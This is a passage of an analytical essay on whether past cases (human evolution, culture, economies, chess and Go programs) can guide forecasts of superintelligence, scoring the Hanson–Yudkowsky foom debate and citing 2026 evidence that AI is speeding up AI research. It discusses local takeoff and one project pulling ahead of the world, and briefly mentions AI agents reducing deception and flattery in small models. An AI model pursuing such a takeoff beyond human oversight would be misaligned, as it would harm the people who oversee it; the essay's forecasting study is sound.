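This suggests that children start out with a special talent for learning from other people, and that much of our advantage in other areas comes later, from what we learn with that talent. The apes were at a disadvantage, though, because they had to learn from adults of another species. Two-year-olds' brains are also still growing. Part of their later lead over apes must come from that growth, and the experiment can't separate it from the effects of learning.

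Adult humans don't outperform chimpanzees at everything either. Vinding notes that chimpanzees do better on some tests of working memory. According to a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, they also do better at certain games in which the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

### Cumulative culture

The talent for learning from others makes possible cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. Most people can learn arithmetic with the numerals 0 to 9, but few could have invented them. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recommends a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich collected cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the food. He also describes isolated groups that became too small to preserve their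 skills and forgot how to make things such as boats.

The dates support the view that culture was important. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For more than nine-tenths of our history, people with brains much like ours had no farms, cities or books. They were clever and adaptable, with fire and good tools, but showed little sign that humans would one day reach the Moon.

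Ngo explains why culture might develop quickly once it starts. If people copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes at the 10th copy on average. At 95%, it comes at the 20th. A small improvement in copying therefore doubles how long a skill survives, which gives people twice as long to improve it.

The main reply is that brains had to change before culture could accumulate. Starting in 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, among people and taught her sign language. She learned well over a hundred signs but never came close to holding the kind of conversation a four-year-old can. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees can transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He thinks they would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years.

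Both sides are right, so it is impossible to say what share of our success comes from the brain, just as it is impossible to say what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Human brains achieve little without culture, and chimpanzees gain little from being exposed to ours. Brains and culture also shaped each other. Cooking, for example, is part of culture, and it probably helped our ancestors feed larger brains.

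This means that the gap in power between people and chimpanzees doesn't show what a better brain would achieve alone. AI has also already had one of the benefits that our ancestors had to wait for, because a language model is trained on much of what people have written. A commenter doubted that the same model could have done much if trained in 1950, without the internet to learn from.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the comparison some people still draw between AI and human evolution. Evolution slowly built brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could change them, and these people expect AI to repeat that pattern. A good reason to agree with Pope is that AI development has no waste of learning comparable to the one human culture ended. Before culture, as Cannell points out, whatever an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Once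 our ancestors could pass on what they had learned, an enormous amount of previously wasted learning began to add up. AI developers already pass on much of what one model has learned to the next, through data and code.

### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding argues that the comparison with chimpanzees misleads people because the largest human gains can't happen again. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, and chimpanzees have neither. We went from no physics to predicting the motion of the planets with great accuracy, and an AI can only make those predictions slightly better. Cannell makes much the same argument about language, which connected separate brains into societies. He thinks this transition happens only once, and that AI won't repeat it.

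Whether a gain counts as a step from nothing to something depends on what one measures. In Vinding's own example, chimpanzees use only the energy they get from food, while humanity uses hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. If the figure is 600 quintillion, each of eight billion people uses an average of 75 billion joules, about 24 times what a human body gets from food. A 24-fold increase could happen several more times, even though the change from using no external energy to using some cannot happen again. Vinding accepts that such growth will continue but regards it as a difference of quantity only.

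Yudkowsky agrees that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained nearly all the benefits of crossing them. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and no one can copy Einstein's skills into a thousand other heads. We might have gained only 1% of what sharing knowledge could offer. The best reply, which he gives himself, is that the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%. Starting to accumulate knowledge could transform a species, while accumulating much more might only speed up its progress.

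Ngo's arithmetic of copying helps to decide between these possibilities. Writing and printing already preserve explicit knowledge very well. We still have Euclid's proofs after 2,300 years, and a perfect digital copy would add little. But much of what an expert surgeon or engineer knows can't be put into words and is lost when they retire, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system whole. The gain from better copying should therefore be largest in work that depends on experience, and smallest in subjects like mathematics, where books already contain most of what experts know.

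One reader objected that Cannell's arguments would also have implied that humans couldn't pull far ahead of other animals, whose brains were efficient too. Cannell's answer is that language was a special case. But later improvements of the same kind, such as writing, printing and organised science, each let people build on more of one another's work. Before each of them, someone could have said that the important step had already happened. This doesn't show that another large step is coming, but it makes the claim that none are left hard to believe.

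### Does the cleverer animal win?

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the comparison rests on a single case. Leopards sometimes kill the chimpanzees that live near them, whereas chimpanzees should dominate leopards if greater intelligence generally brought control. Nobody seems to have found a general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls the others. Human dominance looks more like the result of crossing a threshold, and it is an open question whether there is another threshold above human intelligence.

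The objection is sound, and it weakens the comparison without making it worthless. An AI would already have language, science and access to human technology, so it would start on our side of the threshold. Relations between chimpanzees and leopards are therefore an even worse guide to AI than our relations with chimpanzees.

Vinding and Hanson both think we would understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand us. We know physics, economics and a good deal about minds in general, and this knowledge would apply to any machine. That seems right, but general understanding gives only limited protection, just as knowing all the rules of chess doesn't keep a beginner from losing to the world champion.

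The comparison is weakest as evidence for a local takeoff. Yudkowsky himself says our ancestors drew so far ahead of other apes because their improvements were genetic, and genes could not pass between species. Ideas do pass between countries, so a poorer country can grow faster than a rich one by adopting what others have already worked out. Whether a leading AI project pulled away would depend on how easily its rivals could copy its advances. Rivals that could hire its staff, read its papers or study its products would be much better able to keep up than chimpanzees were.

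## The case that no past case is a guide

Schools, firms, science and evolution all differ from AI in ways that matter to a forecast, and some people conclude that comparing them with AI is a waste of time. The strongest version of this view is that we can learn nothing about superintelligence from the past. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge comes close to this view when he describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

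A more cautious version of the argument is that past cases show what could happen but not what is likely. *Against most AI risk analogies* grants that a pet chimpanzee attacking its owner illustrates a logical possibility for AI, but denies that the comparison makes that possibility plausible.

The most modest version of this argument is that past cases inform parts of the problem, but none is a model for all of it. Yudkowsky takes this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He lists a dozen observations about chess programs, chips, brains, scientific papers and the world economy. Some of these things grew exponentially and others barely grew. He concludes that there is no single law of growth, and that each record shows what one kind of investment produced under particular conditions.

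### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complains about "reference class tennis" and gives the debate over the intelligence explosion as an example. A LessWrong user called taw classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, which taw said had always been wrong. Hanson classed it with jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky writes that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the change from natural selection to human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". The futurist Ray Kurzweil prefers Moore's law. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* offers many more options, with a survey of 55 analogies for AI that isn't meant to be exhaustive.

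Yudkowsky mainly objects that only the outcome will show which reference class was right. If one AI project races ahead of everyone, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled the invention of farming. If nothing happens, they will say it resembled a failed prophecy.

He accepts the method for jobs that people repeat, such as Christmas shopping or student essays, where they can use when they finished last time to predict when they will finish next. This is like using the balls already drawn from a barrel to predict the next one. A forecaster of superintelligence has only a few past cases, and each may be of a different kind, as if drawn from a different barrel.

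People who agree on which past cases are relevant can still disagree about what to infer from them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson said that the obvious guide to meeting aliens is how past meetings between peoples went. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious guide isn't instead the trend across those meetings. If contact has become more peaceful as technology has improved, the trend suggests that aliens would be extremely peaceful.

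But the many possible classes aren't all equally good, because which similarities matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. In the 2008 debate, Hanson used the example of a hammer. Someone choosing wall decorations can sensibly compare it with a mask of the same colour and texture, but someone packing a tool kit needs to compare weights. Taw's class may show how easily people come to believe in a new world, but it is little help in judging how quickly AI research can proceed, because the prophets weren't doing research.

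Knowing what we want to predict doesn't always settle which past case to use. The histories of computer chips and of the whole economy are both records of research, but they imply opposite forecasts for automated research. That is a reason to be less confident in either forecast. Hanson is himself less confident than Yudkowsky's account suggests. When Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if his series of growth jumps didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

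### What is new about a digital mind

A better argument against using past cases as a guide starts from abilities that no earlier mind had. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes many of them, including the ability to be copied. A person needs two or three decades of growing up and training before doing productive work, and an American family spends more than $200,000 on a child in the first 18 years. The only cost of copying a digital mind is access to the hardware that runs it.

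Digital minds could also be much faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky infers that thinking a million times faster should be physically possible, in which case a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Sotala points out that even a mind that is only 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking each year.

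A digital mind could edit itself directly. It could make thousands of copies, change each one differently, test them all and keep the best. Copies could also share what they learn. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI chief executive that sends out specialised copies of itself and then absorbs everything they have learned, whereas a human executive relies on filtered reports.

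For Yudkowsky, the most important feature is that an AI would be designing itself. In the debate with Hanson, he compares past progress to a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the barrow moved faster the further it had gone, its progress would be exponential. In this comparison, the labourer never gets stronger because people have invented all their technology with brains of roughly the same design.

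Each feature could remove a limit on earlier progress, but each also leaves some limit in place.

| What is new | Limit it could remove | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Decades to raise and train each worker | Chips and power to run the copies |
| Higher speed | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting for tests, deliveries and construction |
| Direct editing | A brain design that nobody can change | Finding out which changes help |
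| Shared memory | Years of teaching, and skills lost when people retire | Mistakes that every copy shares |
| A designer that improves itself | The roughly constant ability of human researchers | Improvements that get harder to find |

Very few of the past growth factors that Hanson counts raised the overall growth rate, which is a useful check on the view that novelty alone implies an explosion. If three of 60 past factors made a large difference, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next one should give it a 5% chance of doing the same.

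But we also know that superintelligence would change the minds that do the work. If we compare it only with earlier new kinds of mind, we have to include elephants, crows and octopuses as well as humans. Those animals also have distinctive minds but have not transformed the world as humans have, so citing only humans would mean choosing a case by its result.

Hanson's own forecast of much faster growth relies on copying minds, which would let companies turn hardware into skilled workers almost at once. His dispute with Yudkowsky is therefore mainly about how much would be added by making minds faster, larger and better designed. Yudkowsky thinks this would add more than extra copies would, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human. Hanson told him that leaving such effects out of a model didn't mean he thought they were negligible.

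### Predicting a more intelligent mind

Early in his career, Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the idea with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, uses chess to explain why. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. So nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent player will do, except in games simple enough for a person to play perfectly.

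This limit applies to predicting moves, but not to predicting results. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You are equally unsure of each program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

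The chess example makes prediction look easier than it would be with a superintelligence. We know Deep Blue is trying to win, and we have records of how well it plays. People might not know what a superintelligence was trying to do or how good it was at doing it. They would still know some of its limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that unavoidable uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make the motion of larger objects unpredictable surprisingly soon, however intelligent the observer is. A superintelligence's plan would therefore also fail if it depended on a long chain of exact predictions.

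Vinge's limit also applies only once AI is more intelligent than the forecaster. It is a serious obstacle to predicting what a superintelligence could do, but a much smaller one to estimating how quickly people and human-level AI systems could build one.

Vinge himself made predictions of that kind. He based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that speed alone would not be enough, because a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. When he asked what would happen a month or two after superintelligence arrived, he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to: The rise of humankind". He would have had no grounds for any of this if the past were no guide at all.

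If no past case were a guide, nobody would have grounds for confidence in either direction. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises people who say that nobody can predict anything about AI and then conclude that it will be fine. Total ignorance would not support a forecast of disaster either.

### Precedented, therefore harmless

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat any precedent as reassuring. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* gives the example of someone who says that an exploding star is manageable because governments have controlled hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light elements. The two do belong in one category, but governments can control bombs because building them takes rare materials and large factories. A precedent is reassuring only if whatever made the earlier case manageable is still present.

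MIRI's reply to Chollet supplies a real example of the fallacy, which one reader said might be a straw man because the page quotes nobody who argues this way. Chollet writes that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and that better brains "will not qualitatively affect" the process. Yudkowsky answers that a nuclear bomb is also just a positive feedback loop, but runs much faster than human thought. He is right that earlier loops don't show how fast the next will run. But Chollet also argues that bottlenecks hold such loops back, and the charge of fallacy doesn't address that argument.

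The opposite mistake would be to conclude that a superintelligence would have no limits because it has no precedent. Few serious writers seem to claim that it would have no limits at all. Yudkowsky accepts that even the most intelligent system could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of matter and usable energy. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that we may be unable to set a low upper limit on what an AI could achieve in a field whose rules we don't fully know, which is different from saying that there is no limit.

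A milder form is easier to find. Chollet expects an AI with a superhuman brain to achieve no more than a clever person. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asks, for instance, whether such an AI couldn't "eat the stock market" or solve protein folding and build its own biological systems. His questions show that Chollet hasn't ruled these things out, but not that an AI could do them, or do them soon. Yudkowsky also warns against moving from "some experience is necessary" to "a lot of experience is necessary". It is just as wrong to assume that a little is enough because nobody has proved that it isn't. People on both sides of this debate make these mistakes, though nobody seems to have counted how often.

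### Analogies and causal models

People who reject analogies often go on using them. Yudkowsky writes that he would rather not reason by analogy, yet he answers Chollet with analogies to chimpanzees, mice and neutrons. Holme wants people to stop basing arguments about AI on human society, and admits in the same sentence that he has just done so. Patel stresses that automated firms would be very unlike human ones, then compares the difference to the one between bacteria and complex cells.

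Some of these uses are legitimate. For example, the human lead over chimpanzees is a counterexample to the claim that a mind can never get far ahead because its environment limits it. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the argument holds whether or not AI resembles an ape.

Yudkowsky's alternative is a causal model, which describes step by step how something produces its results. In his example, you can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people. With a causal model, you can predict this from what hemlock does to the connection between nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. The causal prediction can extend to a new kind of animal if its nerves work the same way.

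Economics has a well-known example of why this matters. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s the US Federal Reserve tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, but employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists should instead model the preferences and constraints behind people's choices, since these would stay the same when policy changed.

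Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart of computing power showed the same steady growth even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the ability of the minds designing them. That would be a remarkable coincidence. Human engineers produced the historical trend, so engineers who work much faster should produce a faster one, even if nobody can say how much faster.

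Nobody can observe "how hard the next chip is" as directly as they can count transistors. Many causal models can fit the same history and give different forecasts, and Yudkowsky concedes that there is a lot of room for error. In 2008 he could not think of a past case in which this kind of reasoning had clashed with a simple extrapolation, so he had no record of which does better. The speed of individual processors may be such a case. It rose steadily for decades until the trend broke down in 2004, and engineers who had calculated how much heat faster chips would give off had warned that it couldn't continue.

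Those engineers took their figures from earlier chips, and causal models of AI also depend on the past. A model of automated research needs estimates of how much adding researchers helps and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and both come from historical records. Sotala's case for self-editing uses history too. He cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

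The origin of life is the strongest example for the view that the past is no guide. For billions of years the universe contained stars and rocks but nothing that copied itself, so no earlier event resembled what came next. Yudkowsky argues that an observer could still, in principle, have foreseen some of it from the behaviour of atoms, which had a long record and didn't change when life began. He doubts that he would have managed it himself.

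The modest version of the position therefore holds. Past cases show what is possible, and they also supply numbers for judging which forecasts are more likely. But a forecaster has to check, part by part, whether a new feature of AI has removed the limit that shaped the past record.

### Copying and the wait for results

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers. In each round, every researcher spends four weeks designing one change to an AI system and six weeks waiting for tests, and then the laboratory adopts the best of the ten changes. A new researcher takes 25 years to raise and train.

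Now the laboratory can copy its researchers, and it makes 1,000 copies that each think a hundred times as fast as the originals. The 25-year limit no longer applies, and neither does any forecast based on how slowly universities produce scientists. The design work takes about seven hours instead of four weeks. But the tests still take six weeks, so each round shrinks only from ten weeks to just over six.

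The laboratory does have more changes to choose from. If the value of these changes follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 1,000 will be about 2.1 times as good, on average, as the best of ten. Together with the shorter rounds, this makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. The laboratory's capacity for thinking has grown 10,000-fold, but its researchers spend nearly all of each round waiting. It also needs a hundred times as many chips for its tests.

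The standard research equation counts all of that capacity as labour and gives a very different answer. Even if the rate of progress grows only with the square root of research labour, 10,000 times as much labour makes progress 100 times as fast. The equation leaves out the time spent waiting for tests to finish. In a discussion of AI economics published by Epoch AI, one speaker warned that such models can mislead people because they set no hard limit on how much research can go on in parallel.

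If each test took an hour instead of six weeks, the same copying and speed would make progress about 180 times as fast. So the length of the tests matters far more here than the fact that nobody has copied a researcher before. Records from other fields where people wait for results, such as drug trials, remain a reasonable guide to the laboratory with six-week tests, but not to the one with one-hour tests.

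The researchers might also learn to predict, without testing, which changes will work. People can do this to some extent, and a more intelligent mind could presumably do it better. Past cases help least in estimating how much better, because all recorded research so far was done by minds within the human range or by AI systems that people were still directing.

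## Checking the comparisons against the record of AI

Several people who compared AI with firms, economies or brains also wrote down what they expected AI to do. Those expectations are now nine to eighteen years old, and enough has happened since to check many of them.

The comparisons are hard to score fairly because the writers rarely stated them as predictions. A 2023 essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searches the two men's 700-page debate for claims that later events could test ("foom" is their word for a sudden, local intelligence explosion). Its author found the search painful. The essay scores each claim by asking whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened, which is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement.

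Forecasters' memories of their own arguments add to the problem. Yudkowsky later recalled having argued that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", which suggested that one system could learn many fields. He said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had gone even further in the direction he had argued for. The essay reports that searching the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but crediting him with the forecast would require a dated quotation.

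### AlphaGo Zero

The Go program AlphaGo Zero was an early test in the debate in October 2017. The AI company DeepMind gave it the rules of the game but no human games to study. It had one neural network instead of the earlier AlphaGo's two, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to hold back any rapid rise in ability, yet the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson also expected AI laboratories to depend on components from many other companies, but AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need them. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any system redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted he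 hadn't foreseen this and had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much human knowledge. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the long record of chess programs.

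AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple learning method can overtake people quickly without inherited knowledge in a field with exact rules and almost unlimited practice. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person about 2,700 years at five games a day, so it learned very inefficiently by Chollet's standard. In 2018, Facebook released its own superhuman Go program, built on the same method, so DeepMind's lead was short.

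AlphaGo Zero did not show how AI would learn in less tidy fields. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II had to start from human games. The 2023 essay says the same of OpenAI's program for Dota 2, but that program learned by playing against itself, although its designers scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy. Language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, then learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

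Since 2024, companies have added a lot of practice on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. But o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Training after pretraining evidently made most of the difference. Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter a great deal, but practice could also add a lot to it quickly, as Yudkowsky argued.

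### Hanson and Yudkowsky's other predictions

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. He thought AI was then about ten important insights, or perhaps only one or two, away from superhuman ability. Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small insights from a large community. In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that a system able to do a wide range of tasks "probably needs thousands of good modules", and that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". He saw no plausible way for one project with a tiny share of the world's resources to out-innovate everyone else.

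| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a hand-written database of facts, the Cyc project, lead to AI? | Promising | No | The leading systems don't use one |
| Which would come first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | The copy, by a small margin | AI | AI is far ahead |
| Would improvements spread between projects? | Yes, as designs converged | Very little | They spread widely |
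| Would AI need enormous computing power? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| What would give one system many abilities? | Thousands of modules | A general design | One network has many abilities |
| Would a small project leap far ahead of the world? | No | Probably | None has |

Hanson was most wrong about timing. He wrote of centuries, but only 12 years later AI systems do a large share of the programming at the companies that build them. His claim about "thousands of modules" was also largely wrong. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trains its models in thousands of separate practice environments, so broad ability still takes a lot of detailed work. But that work goes into one network, and what the network learns in one environment can help it in another.

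He did much better on how AI companies would compete. Most of them settled on one basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text alike. No company has kept a lasting lead. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Claude's top score rose by 4.7 points between June and August 2026 alone, so a gap of three points is worth a month or two. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's as the public gets them, which may exaggerate the gap.)

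The leading companies are further ahead of the public than their released models show, though not necessarily further ahead of each other. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3. OpenAI also had an unreleased model, but Anthropic doesn't know its score.

People still dispute how easily AI systems can share what they have learned. The 2023 essay gives this point to Hanson, because engineers routinely build new systems on networks that others have trained, and can even average the weights of two image generators that share a design. One commenter would have given it to Yudkowsky, arguing that two language models can learn from each other's outputs but that nobody knows how to move a piece of knowledge directly from one to the other. Hanson and Yudkowsky had not said precisely what would count as sharing.

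The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. Another commenter thought each had been "super wrong" about something important: Hanson about how soon AI would come and how general it would be, and Yudkowsky about computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world. This is fairer than a single total, because the total depends on how many questions the scorer asks about each topic.

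### Algorithms and computing power

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as clever as a person could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. Modern AI began with a breakthrough in 2012, when researchers ran an old kind of neural network on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger. Until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. The essay therefore judged this prediction clearly in Hanson's favor.

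Kaplan has since given evidence that partly offsets this. He reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan also thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run.

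This is still a huge amount of computing. A good desktop computer in 2008 could do about 50 billion operations a second, so 10^26 operations would have taken it some 60 million years. The figure doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about running a finished mind of the best possible design, not about training one. But it is evidence against his picture of a small group reaching superintelligence with little hardware.

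The gains from algorithms and from computing power also cannot be fully separated. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require computing power, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some algorithms also help mainly in large systems. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that discovered the design only after buying more chips could credit the gain to either the design or the chips. Davidson thinks this matters little for current estimates if companies measure their algorithms every few months, but he wants them to publish the data.

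### Chollet and the test he devised

Chollet wrote in 2017 that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. This was true, but he took it as evidence that all intelligence is specialised, and later AI counts against that conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model can design circuit boards and fill in tax forms.

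AI abilities remain uneven, which is closer to what Chollet had in mind. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at simple puzzle games even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

Those games were ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet began. Each game puts the player in an unfamiliar world without stating the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions the player takes to finish each level, compared with people who are also seeing it for the first time. Actions taken to work out the rules count as much as any others, so the test comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks.

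| Date in 2026 | System | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The September figures are from *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reported the standard scores for November.

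A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

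A system's ability depended heavily on its surroundings, which fits what Chollet has always said. But his argument against an intelligence explosion depends on surroundings improving slowly, and engineers improved these by changing two settings. Even on the standard set-up, the best score rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Part of that rise may have come from companies working on this particular kind of game once the test was public.

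Small teams have made rapid progress too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 test rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The winners published their programs, which run without an internet connection. Publishing them fits Hanson's view that useful improvements spread, and the higher score shows that a large gain can begin outside a giant company.

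### AI systems as AI researchers

The evidence closest to Good's argument is about how much AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, but Kwa (2026) argues that it implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

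METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the results instead. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate of this speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

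If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better algorithms and larger training runs. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, research labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates an increase of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

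The assumption about experiments matters a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power. In the model he uses, the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes research 2.1 times as fast, whereas quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Counting the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

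The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that dates from 2024. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and then stayed constant. Anthropic's speed doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-off benefit a year later. If so, its speed should now stay constant too, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should increase it again. The data up to December 2026 are too few and too noisy to tell which explanation is right.

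Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Tests of what the models can do show no comparable acceleration, which adds to the uncertainty.

Even well-informed forecasters expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A doubling is far less than the jump in weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described, but more than Engelbart's team ever got from its tools.

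AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Choosing what to work on is a different skill. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, while the paper estimates that a person would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

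With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20, so the test can't show that the newer models are worse than the old ones. It does suggest that a year of rapid gains elsewhere brought little or no gain here. Research on human experts would lead us to expect this, because an agent that reduces a measurable fault learns at once whether its idea worked, while the value of a research proposal may take years to become clear.

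### Famous theorems and ordinary productivity

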